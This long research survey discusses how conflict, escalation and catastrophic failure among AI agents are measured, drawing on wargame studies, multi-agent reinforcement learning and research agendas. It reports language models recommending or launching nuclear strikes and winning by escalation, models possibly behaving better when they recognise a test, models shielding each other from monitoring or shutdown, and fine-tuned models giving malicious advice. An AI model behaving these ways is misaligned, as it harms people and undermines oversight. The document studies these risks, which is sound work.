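Researchers have also looked for escalation in simulated crises run by language models. They usually score the severity of each action and check whether the scores rise. In an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model govern fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. The scores were:

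| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A country's daily score is the sum of its actions' scores. All five models in the study escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without an attack.

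This score measures severity, not retaliation. An unprovoked attack counts as much as an equally violent defence against one, and fifteen acts of posturing count as much as a nuclear strike. A rising score could mean that the countries are responding to each other more and more harshly, or that each is independently becoming more aggressive.

The score also depends heavily on the instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated the study with one small model, Mistral-7B. Adding fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its output less random cut the score to 3.33.

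*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more capable models and followed the moves of two opponents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000), and saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which included threats, and 18% of the time after actions at the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

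Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they produced compliance. The 25% figure alone doesn't establish this, because an opponent that didn't de-escalate may have stayed at the same level. It would also help to know how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions.

The ladder treats threats differently from the earlier scale. Major conventional operations score 80, but nuclear signalling, in which nobody uses a weapon, scores 125. Threatening a strategic nuclear strike scores at least 850, while using tactical nuclear weapons can score as little as 450. These scores are reasonable if they are meant to show how close the countries are to catastrophe, but they can't be used to measure harm.

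Payne's simulation also included accidents that randomly replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one. Only that model was told about the accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised an already extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder. We should measure a model's tendency to escalate by the actions it chose, even though its opponent can respond only to the actions that occurred.

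Other recent tests study individual decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 76 escalation scenarios, varying which country was making the decision. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. But when the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of a model's usual multiplier.

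*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) comes closer to testing a response to provocation, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. The models' escalation rate was 28.6% when the prompt emphasised coercion, 10.9% when it emphasised fundamental norms of international law, and 10.7% at baseline. The paper attributes the rise under coercion partly to reciprocal anger. This fits a tendency to retaliate, but the rates don't show whether the replies were harsher than the provocations.

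### What counts as a feud

Looking at sequences does distinguish a feud from a single sanction. If the free-rider in case 6 pays the fine and starts contributing, no further harm or escalation follows, so the sanction isn't conflict under this definition. Neither is the match (case 1) or a single price cut (case 7).

A price war might count as conflict if conflict is defined as escalating retaliation. The Systems Thinker, a management publication, describes two companies that respond to each other's sales promotions with their own, partly because each exaggerates the threat from its rival. If one firm's price cut costs its rival 4 and the rival's response costs the first firm 5, the response does more harm than the original cut, although customers benefit from both.

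Counting the customers' gains seems a better way to exclude price wars than requiring each reply to be costly harm. That requirement would exclude price wars, since a firm usually cuts its price to avoid a larger loss, but it would also exclude a feud in which two clans steal each other's cattle, as long as every raid was profitable. If we count the customers' gains instead, the feud still qualifies as conflict.

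The definition's biggest gap is that it excludes attacks that draw no retaliation. A person who burns a stranger's money (case 5) starts no sequence if the stranger can't respond, and neither does a country that destroys its enemy in one blow. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the second kind of attack. Each model advised a country that could launch nuclear weapons at an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In one version, the country was about to win anyway. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in all 30 runs of that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40%, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With Japanese prompts, Sonnet's rate fell to zero.

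The prompt described an academic game in which the country's leaders expected to win, so these rates may not predict advice in a real crisis. It also included nine rounds of earlier escalation, so the launch could count as the last step in a sequence. The definition would miss an identical launch without that history, even though the launch would be just as destructive.

Total harm can be large even when the multiplier is low, if the first injury is large. An initial injury of 1,000 with a multiplier of 0.5 leads to total harm of 2,000. An exchange that starts with an injury of 1 and has a multiplier of 1.1 takes 56 acts to reach that total. The multiplier also doesn't show who started the exchange. An agent that often attacks first but never retaliates has a multiplier of zero, while its victims may have high ones. Researchers should therefore record unprovoked harm separately.

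### When the other side backs down

Harsh retaliation sometimes ends an exchange. If A does harm of 10, B retaliates with 50 and A gives up, whether this counts as conflict depends on how many retaliations the definition requires. If one is enough, any disproportionate fine counts as conflict. If it requires more, this exchange doesn't count, because B retaliated harshly enough to stop A from responding.

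It makes more sense to judge each reply by its own multiplier, which is 5 here whether or not A responds. Then an agent's score wouldn't depend on how easily its opponents gave up.

A crushing reply may do the least harm if it ends the exchange. Suppose both sides would otherwise return 90% of the harm they received. A reply of 9 would bring the further harm to 90, including the reply itself, while a reply of 50 that ended the exchange would limit it to 50. If the larger reply failed and the exchange continued at the same rate, the further harm would be 500. The crushing reply therefore does less harm on average only if it works more than 91% of the time. An agent with good evidence of such odds could defend its reply as deterrence, though the 25% rate of de-escalation in Payne's games suggests such odds would be unusual.

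If a threat alone makes the other side back down, nobody has been injured, so there is no injury for retaliation to multiply. Such a case is coercion without a fight, as in the surrender (case 4), and belongs in a separate record of threats. But winning by escalation often involves more than threats. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against the other models in Payne's simulation, largely because it would escalate further than they would. Across the whole tournament, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games.

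## How experiments with learning agents and language models score conflict

On Payne's escalation ladder, each hostile option had a severity before the simulation began. In another line of research, the agents start without knowing how to attack and learn by trial and error in a simple simulated world. Researchers have to decide which of the resulting behaviour counts as conflict.

### Learning to fire

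*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sequential social dilemma, which unfolds over many small moves. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma (case 2), an agent just picks "defect". In a sequential version, it first has to learn how to move and aim, and it can be more or less cooperative. Researchers check that the game is still a social dilemma by pairing cooperative and uncooperative agents in every combination, putting their average rewards in a two-by-two payoff table, and seeing whether the rewards meet the usual conditions.

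In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns a point and grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. A hit doesn't change either agent's points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. Leibo and colleagues scored aggression by the beam-use rate, the number of times the agents fired divided by the time both were in play.

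After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than an agent could collect them, the agents had no reason to fire. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more often, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Patience usually makes cooperation easier to sustain in repeated games, but these agents treated each other as part of their surroundings and did not reason about how the other would respond.

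The beam-use rate is based on acts, like a definition based on costly harm, but it doesn't measure what the attacker gives up by firing. Firing takes time that an agent could spend picking apples. When apples are scarce, having them all to itself can more than make up for the lost time, so much of the firing in these experiments was probably selfish rather than spiteful. The rate also counts shots that miss.

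### Fighting that saves the commons

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) puts a larger group of agents in a field where apples grow back faster if there are other apples nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if there are more than four apples around it, a 1% chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none, so if the agents strip an area bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

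Training went through three phases. At first the agents wandered around, picked whatever apples they found and soon stopped using the beam. After about 900 episodes they picked so efficiently that they stripped the field. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to remove each other, first when apples were scarce and later even when they were plentiful. The harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level, because fewer agents were picking at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often depleted the field before the episode ended.

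The beam also let agents keep others out. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. That agent took over a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who mostly depleted the rest of the map. In another, everyone could fire, and inequality was greater on maps with walled areas that had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time.

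### Four measures of an episode

Perolat and colleagues describe each episode with four measures. Suppose $N$ agents play for $T$ steps, agent $i$ collects a total reward of $R_i$, and $t_i$ is the average step at which it collects a reward. For a single episode, the measures are:

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}, \qquad \text{Equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i},$$

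$$\text{Sustainability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i, \qquad \text{Peace} = N - \frac{\text{steps agents spend timed out}}{T}.$$

Perolat and colleagues define peace as the average number of agents not timed out. They describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula divides the total reward by the number of steps rather than the number of players.

To see how the measures work, suppose two agents, A and B, play for ten steps, and each can pick one apple per step. A poor orchard starts with four apples, and after each step one grows back if at least two are left, up to the original four. A rich orchard always has enough apples for both. If A attacks, it spends the first step firing while B picks an apple, and B is then out for the other nine steps.

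| Episode | Apples for A and B | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor orchard, both pick as fast as they can | 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Poor orchard, they take turns | 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Poor orchard, A attacks | 9, 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Rich orchard, nobody attacks | 10, 10 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Rich orchard, A attacks | 9, 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

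When both agents pick as fast as they can in the poor orchard, they ruin it but still get the highest possible peace score, 2. If A attacks instead, the harvest doubles but the peace score falls to 1.1.

The two attacks get identical scores on all four measures, although A gains from only one of them. In the poor orchard, A ends up with 9 apples instead of the 3 it would have had from a picking race, and B with 1 instead of 2, so the attack is selfish. In the rich orchard, A gives up 1 apple to make B lose 9, which is costly harm. To tell the attacks apart, we need to know what would have happened without them, and none of the measures includes this.

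Peace therefore measures conflict as harm received, added up over the whole group. It doesn't show who fired, what they lost by firing, or whether they were guarding a harvest or taking revenge. Efficiency comes closest to measuring avoidable welfare loss, but only if the researcher also knows the best total the agents could have reached. Equality and sustainability don't measure conflict under either definition. Two agents that each picked only one apple, in the last step, would get the highest possible sustainability score, 10.

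Perolat and colleagues' results show why peace is a poor stand-in for welfare. Late in training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that didn't, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium everyone fired. But average rewards were highest when seven of the players did not use the beam and the rest did, so the group did better with some fighting than with none.

### The four measures in recent work

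Researchers still use these measures. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports all four for DRIVE, a method in which agents compare rewards and adjust them to discourage exploitation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the adjustment swaps the payoffs of the lone defector and the lone cooperator. In case 2, defecting against a cooperator would then earn 0 instead of 5, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

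Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with a rival method in which agents give each other fixed tokens, using a version of the apple game with twelve agents and changing the size of the rewards during training. When rewards shrank over time, the rival method became worse at preserving the apples, but its agents spent less time timed out than DRIVE's. Ranking the methods by peace would therefore have favored the rival method even though its agents' cooperation was breaking down.

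A two-agent version of the game gives an even odder result. The average rewards per step were:

| | The other is peaceful | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 0.3, 0.3 | −0.01, 0.9 |
| **Attacks** | 0.9, −0.01 | 0.06, 0.06 |

Altmann and colleagues call this a Prisoner's Dilemma because the payoffs rank in the right order. But a one-sided attack produces a total of 0.89, compared with 0.6 for mutual peace. If the two agents took turns attacking in alternate episodes, each would average 0.445 instead of 0.3, so their peace is a conflict under the Pareto definition. The payoffs also fail one of Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, which requires mutual peace to produce a higher total than a one-sided attack.

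The two agents could in principle get the same rewards without attacking, by taking turns to stay away from the apples. An agent that stood still and picked nothing would also earn −0.01 per step, because that is the penalty for each step that passes. The agents had not learned to take turns, so the apparent benefit of violence may partly be a failure to find a better way of sharing.

### How much the agents would have to share

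Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure the game instead of the agents' behaviour in it. Each agent keeps a share $\sigma$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ receives

$$R'_i = \sigma R_i + \frac{1-\sigma}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The self-interest level is the largest share the agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. In case 2, if Column cooperates, Row gets $5\sigma$ by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so $\sigma$ must be below 0.6. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and $5(1-\sigma)$ by cooperating, so $\sigma$ need only be below 0.8. The self-interest level is therefore 0.6.

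No such calculation is possible in a game with thousands of steps, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They started with agents that kept all their rewards and had learned to act selfishly. They then lowered the share each agent kept, in stages, until the group's total reward was about as high as it ever got. In Commons Harvest, where seven agents share patches of apples, this happened at a level between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, it happened between 0.25 and 0.29. After training, one agent in Clean Up cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' harvest.

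The levels aren't directly comparable between groups of different sizes. Commons Harvest has a lower level than the Prisoner's Dilemma in case 2 (about 0.3 against 0.6), but it requires less concern for any one other agent, because an agent there divides what it gives away among six others. To cooperate in Commons Harvest, an agent has to value another's apple at between a third and two-fifths of its own, compared with two-thirds for the other's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

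Like Axelrod's measure, the self-interest level describes the game and can't rank the agents that play it. The estimate also depends on how the agents learn. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had never encountered other agents, the groups learned to cooperate even when each agent kept slightly more of its own rewards.

### Choosing the highest total

Language models can read a description of a dilemma and answer at once, so researchers can test them on many more situations. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, written with the help of a language model and each based on one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. The same model usually plays both sides. The pair succeeds if its choices lead to the highest total payoff.

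Across 15 models, the newest from late 2025, pairs succeeded 61% of the time. The table leaves out the sixth game, in which the players' interests don't clash and nearly every model succeeded. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, like the two people arranging a meeting.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination | All games |
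|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 40% | 31% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 57% | 85% | 89% | 63% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 80% | 61% |

This score is close to a definition of conflict as avoidable welfare loss, but it uses totals instead of the Pareto frontier. In case 2, the outcome where only one player defects would count as a failure even though it is on the frontier. The score also counts failures in the Coordination scenarios, which Hammond and colleagues would class as miscoordination rather than conflict.

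GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash get the same overall score for different reasons. Gemini usually defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but does well in Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. GPT-5.2 cooperates much more in the Prisoner's Dilemma but often takes the safe option in Stag Hunt. A developer would prefer GPT-5.2 if worried about selfishness and Gemini if worried about excessive caution.

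Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the results. Telling the models that a trusted mediator had privately recommended an action raised the success rate by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, messages and contracts brought back the problem of incompatible commitments. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and mutual crashes rose from 6% without either to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

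### Cooperation in open-ended settings

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the Concordia contest. Researchers submitted agents built on language models for simulated social situations, including haggling, labour disputes and arranging to meet at a pub. The designers decided beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative in each situation. An agent's score was the proportion of everyone in the simulation, including the other agents, who played cooperatively together. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

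This method avoids having to compare one agent's welfare with another's. The designers instead define conflict through their labels, and not cooperating can mean anything from sabotage to bad luck in a negotiation. In the "resident" version, most of the participants were copies of the agent being tested. In the "visitor" version, the tested agent was in the minority, so its score depended heavily on how the other participants behaved.

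GovSim, the test of shared resources mentioned earlier, uses a simpler standard: whether the resource survives. Survival is a rough indicator of avoidable loss. Suppose the fish in a lake double every month, up to a limit of 100. A group that catches 50 a month for a year takes 600 fish in total, and the fish population survives. It also survives if a group catches only 10 a month, but that group gives up four-fifths of the catch. A third group might catch 50 a month until the last month and then take all 100. It would catch 650 fish and leave the lake empty, which would count as a failure under the survival standard, although nobody in the group lost anything within the year.

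*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured nearly the opposite of costly harm. It tested whether five language models would show concern for other models in seven settings. In one, a model had filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs when another model arrived and could not run anything. The first model could help only by pausing or cancelling some of its own jobs, with a deadline approaching. This costly help corresponds to a negative spite weight.

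A model that keeps its place in the queue may be selfish rather than hostile. To measure spite in this setting, researchers would have to let the model give up some of its own computing time to cancel the other model's jobs, without being able to use the freed time itself. More help isn't always better, since models that care about each other might also protect each other from monitoring or shutdown, as Cassel and colleagues note. Hammond and colleagues would class this as collusion, and a test that only scored conflict would not detect it.

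### Incompetence that looks like hostility

Lack of skill can lead an agent to do harm, or make it appear peaceful because it doesn't know how to attack. Leibo and colleagues gave some agents larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour. In Gathering, these agents fired at rivals more often, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. Agents with larger networks hunted alone less often in this game, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The same increase in ability therefore made agents look more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other, with no change in their rewards.

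Willis and colleagues found a case in which agents that seemed selfish had failed to learn what was in their own interest. In a game called Externality Mushrooms, five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give all the reward to the eater, or green ones, which give a larger reward that everyone shares. Agents trained together from the start ate almost nothing but red. Sharing rewards didn't improve the results, even though the game seemed to be a social dilemma, because eating green was already in each agent's own interest. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits when others eat the new ones. The agents failed to discover this because the benefit came much later.

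Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to their attitude to others. For example, Cobben and colleagues' software counted an answer as a failure if it couldn't identify the model's choice. To separate incompetence from motive, researchers could first check that the model understands the payoffs and can make the best choice for itself when no other agent is involved. If it can't, they can't infer much about its attitude to others from its choices.

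### Wording and test awareness

The same model may also cooperate or defect depending on how the researcher describes the game. Cobben and colleagues' stories originally described the stakes in words. Adding explicit numbers to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories lowered the rate of welfare-maximising choices by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. Randomising the order of the options reduced success in the Coordination scenarios by 10.5 points, which suggests that some pairs had succeeded by both picking the first option listed.

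Concern for other models was just as changeable. In Cassel and colleagues' experiments, Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up its own jobs, but it almost never comforted another model that had received abusive comments. Within a single setting, a model's concern could vary by up to 75 percentage points depending on which model it was dealing with. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured their own families, while Grok treated other models better than copies of itself.

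Models may also behave better when they realise that they are being tested. To check for this, Cobben and colleagues had another language model read the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised the test and changed their answers to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of cases on average and in no more than 2% for any model. This is encouraging, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. A stronger check would compare a model's choices in obvious tests with its choices in situations it has good reason to think are real. Cassel and colleagues moved towards this by giving models working files and a real job queue.

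### Measuring properties instead of scenarios

Tilli, a researcher on cooperative AI, has argued for measuring separate properties of agents instead of scoring whole scenarios. The case for this is strong, because a crash in Chicken could result from spite, a taste for risk, a poor guess about the other driver or a failure to understand the payoffs, and each would need a different remedy. Measuring these properties may also help researchers predict how an agent will behave in untested scenarios.

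The choice in case 5 can isolate one such property, because the stranger is passive and the agent has nothing to predict or negotiate. Risk-taking needs a different test, such as a gamble that affects nobody else. Skill at predicting others needs a third test, in which the agent earns points for correct guesses and its guesses have no other effect. None of these tests closely resembles a war or a price negotiation, so researchers would still need realistic scenarios to check whether the properties predict what agents do there. They would also need to vary the opponents, since the effects of a property such as punitiveness depend on which opponents the agent faces.

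Sensitivity to wording is a more serious difficulty, because an agent may not have a stable property to measure. A researcher could offer an agent the choice in case 5 in twenty settings, with different strangers and different descriptions of the money, and find the most it would pay in each. If it always stopped paying at about 1 point for every 5 destroyed, a spite weight of 0.2 would be a useful description of it. If it paid nothing in half the settings and 3 points in the other half, the average would not match its behaviour in any setting, and the researcher would do better to report which settings made it pay.

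## What research agendas on AI mean by catastrophic conflict

The agents in these experiments compete for apples, tokens and computing time, so even the worst results do very little harm. Several research agendas on AI address far larger losses, but they differ on what would make a loss catastrophic, and not all of them start from conflict.

### Three agendas from 2020

Clifton's agenda covers "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He uses "cooperation failures" to mean potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions between actors with such AI. His examples are destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. The actors can be AI systems or people with powerful but narrow tools.

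When he introduces these failures, Clifton gives a formal definition only of the social dilemma. With $R$, $P$, $T$ and $S$ as before, a two-player game qualifies if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if either "greed" ($T - R$) or "fear" ($P - S$) is positive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma (case 2), greed is 2 and fear is 1. In Stag Hunt, only fear is positive. Clifton's own numbers for Chicken narrowly miss the third condition, because both sides of it are 0.

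None of these conditions concerns the size of the stakes, so a dilemma over five cents can qualify. Clifton expects catastrophe because he thinks that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the actors become more capable, and that some dilemmas will last a long time. Mutual defection in case 2 loses only 4 a round, but two programs that both defected once a second for a year would lose about 126 million.

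*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) starts from cooperation instead, studying situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. It defines pure conflicting interest much as Schelling defined pure conflict, and coercion as an attempt to get something from someone through threats or force. It gives civil war and war between states as examples of costly conflict but doesn't define the term.

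One of their main examples of failed cooperation, the world's poor preparation for pandemics, involves no fighting. They put the death toll of COVID-19 in the millions and the economic damage in the tens of trillions of dollars, and they attribute the poor preparation partly to problems of cooperation. For instance, countries could all gain by sharing data and pooling supplies, but each is under pressure to break its promises in a crisis.

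Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focus on human extinction because it is more concrete than most global catastrophes and easier to agree about. They build their argument on "prepotence" rather than on conflict. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. They call a prepotent technology misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment. Extinction could result from a war between AI systems, but also from a peaceful industrial expansion that made the air unbreathable.

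### From outcomes to properties

Taylor's measurement agenda has the narrower aim of preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, particularly suffering that AI systems create deliberately while in conflict with one another. Researchers can't stage such a conflict to see which systems would start it, so Taylor proposes looking for properties that would make a system more likely to start or escalate one.

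Some of these properties are tendencies in behaviour, such as making large threats, escalating disputes or punishing wrongdoers disproportionately. Others are preferences, namely spite, vengefulness and a taste for risk. Taylor attributes a preference to a system only if the system acts on it across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. Taylor also includes the lack of useful skills, such as finding deals that benefit everyone.

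Ordinary selfishness is not on the list. A taste for risk is on it for a different reason from spite, since a risk-seeking agent need not want to hurt anyone. Taylor expects conflict to make an agent's final resources less predictable, which would deter a risk-seeking agent less than a cautious one. Large threats belong on the list even if they make fights rarer because, as with more destructive wars, the extra harm in each fight can outweigh the reduction in how often fights happen.

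Taylor is fairly uncertain whether measurements of present systems will predict how more powerful ones behave, because nobody can check the predictions in the situations of most concern. Researchers can still check whether different tests of the same property agree, and whether small changes in wording alter the results.

Researchers can also study how these properties carry over to new settings. Taylor describes experiments in which Maxime Riché trains a model to behave spitefully in simple versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, then tests it in other settings. Riché also trains models to be selfish in games where selfishness means defecting, then tests them in games where it may favour cooperation. A model that had learned only self-interest should cooperate in the second kind of game. If a model doesn't, it may have learned to be uncooperative in general.

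The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Taylor's agenda, has since reorganised its research. According to its overview *Research*, which has entries up to 2026, two agendas cover most of its current work. The 2026 entries labelled as agendas concern safe Pareto improvements and "model personas", the characters that language models take on. The first continues Clifton's work on bargaining and includes plans to test whether models behave or reason in ways incompatible with such improvements. The second partly overlaps with Taylor's agenda, since it includes research on how malicious characters arise and how training in one setting affects behaviour in others.

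One result listed there suggests why the second question is important. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. In some models, up to half of the answers were misaligned. The training data had nothing to do with disputes between agents, so a developer who removed every spiteful example from a model's training data might still produce a hostile one.

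### What makes a conflict catastrophic

Research agendas on AI define "catastrophic" by different combinations of the size of a loss, whether anyone can undo it, whether somebody intended it, and whether it falls on people outside the dispute.

Size is the most obvious part of what makes a conflict catastrophic, though comparing it across disputes requires a common unit, such as lives or money. Irreversibility, which is part of the definition of prepotence, can often be treated as size added up over time. If a conflict destroys 20 units a year and has an even chance of ending after each year, the expected total is 40. If the chance of its ending is only 1% a year, the total is 2,000, and if it can never end, the total has no limit. But an outcome can also be permanent even if it was preventable until the moment it happened. Critch and Krueger note that humanity could die out despite having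 the power to prevent this at every step. An arms race could end the same way if each side could disarm on any given day but never did.

Concern about irreversibility can also conflict with concern about war. Clifton suggests that a world with one dominant actor seems at first safer from failures of cooperation than a world with several, but he doubts it is that simple. If the dominant actor were a misaligned prepotent AI, everyone might die without a war. Researchers who aimed only to reduce conflict would still count the absence of rivals as an advantage.

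Intent is central to the outcome Taylor fears, but Critch and Krueger's argument doesn't depend on it. They compare a fast-replicating AI to a virus that kills its host as a side effect of copying itself. Intent can still make the worst outcome worse. If a world with nobody in it has a value of 0, a careless AI that kills everyone brings the value down to 0, but an AI that keeps people alive to make them suffer could bring it far below 0. An agent that harms others for profit also has a reason to stop when the profit runs out, while a spiteful one may not.

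Definitions based on the parties' own losses leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose each country in the war (case 3) loses 10, and fallout from the war makes neighbouring countries lose 1,000 in total. The warring countries' avoidable loss is 20, less than 2% of the total damage. Cooperation can hurt outsiders too. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of criminals who use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trade with each other more reliably. If two countries avoided a war by agreeing to divide a third between them, they would lose nothing, but their agreement could be a catastrophe for the third country.

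### A million small losses and one enormous one

Even with a common unit, averages can be misleading. Suppose two programs each take part in a million interactions. Program A haggles a little too long every time and loses 1 of the 100 units at stake. Program B loses nothing in 999,999 interactions, but in the remaining one it fights a war that destroys all 10 billion units at stake.

| | Program A | Program B |
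|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Average share of the stakes lost | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Average loss per interaction | 1 | 10,000 |
| Chance that 1,000 randomly chosen interactions include a loss | 100% | 0.1% |

A is 10,000 times worse than B when measured by the average share lost, which is a kind of distance from the Pareto frontier, but B is 10,000 times worse than A when measured by the total loss. The rankings differ because the average share gives a dispute over 100 units the same weight as a war over 10 billion.

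Average loss ranks the programs correctly only if the researcher's sample includes the war. In a random sample of 1,000 interactions, B will almost always have a perfect record. To be 95% confident that losses like B's happen less than once in a million interactions, a researcher would need about three million trials without one. The trials would also have to be realistic enough that the program behaves as it would in a real war, which is even harder to arrange.

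Two programs with the same average loss can differ in how catastrophic they are. Suppose B's war destroyed only a million units, the same as A's total. A's losses might take one unit each from a million people who own 100 units apiece, while B's might take all 100 units from each of 10,000 such people. Researchers should therefore report how likely an agent is to cause a loss above some threshold, and how large such losses are, alongside the average.

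Dafoe and colleagues accept that the skills agents need for cooperation can also make them better at coercion, since binding promises and binding threats require much the same technology. They hope that gains in coercive ability will often cancel out through deterrence, and observe that destruction has not increased since the invention of nuclear weapons. But even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, there would have been a 47% chance of getting through the 75 years before their paper without one. The record is therefore encouraging evidence about ordinary wars, but much weaker evidence about the largest possible war.

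### Whether a broad definition helps

Hammond and colleagues count ruined fisheries and races to the bottom on legislation as conflict. The case for this broad definition is that catastrophe doesn't require hostility. They warn, for example, that AI assistants only looking for better deals could move their users' money between banks so quickly that they cause a run on deposits. Critch and Krueger likewise worry that research teams will race to develop AI without enough care for safety, although none of them wants a disaster. A definition limited to malicious acts would exclude both cases.

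A broad definition also lets researchers learn from common failures. Overfishing and arms races can both happen because the parties can't make binding promises, and overfishing is much easier to study. If a method of enforcing promises works for fishing quotas, it may be worth trying for weapons. A researcher who studied only catastrophic wars would have very few cases to learn from, and none with powerful AI systems on both sides.

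One argument against prioritizing the most common failures is that they may have different causes from the worst ones. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' basic preferences as given and ask how to help them cooperate. This approach makes sense for overfishing, where everyone wants more fish, but it can't remove an agent's desire to make others suffer. If most failures come from selfishness and the worst come from spite, research that prioritizes the most common failures will concentrate on selfishness.

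A remedy could reduce ordinary losses while making a disaster more likely. Suppose a new way of making commitments halves a society's ordinary losses from 1 million units a year to 500,000. It also makes threats more credible, which doubles the annual chance of a war that destroys 10 billion units, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected loss from war then rises from 1 million units a year to 2 million, so the society is worse off by 500,000 units a year on average. But in 99.98% of years no such war happens, and the change looks like a success.

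The broad definition is better for studying causes because it doesn't assume that disasters come from hostile agents. It is poor for setting priorities unless researchers also record the size of each loss and who suffers it. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can build environments to test an AI system's disposition to coerce others. These environments would be useful under either definition, since successful threats may leave no loss to measure.
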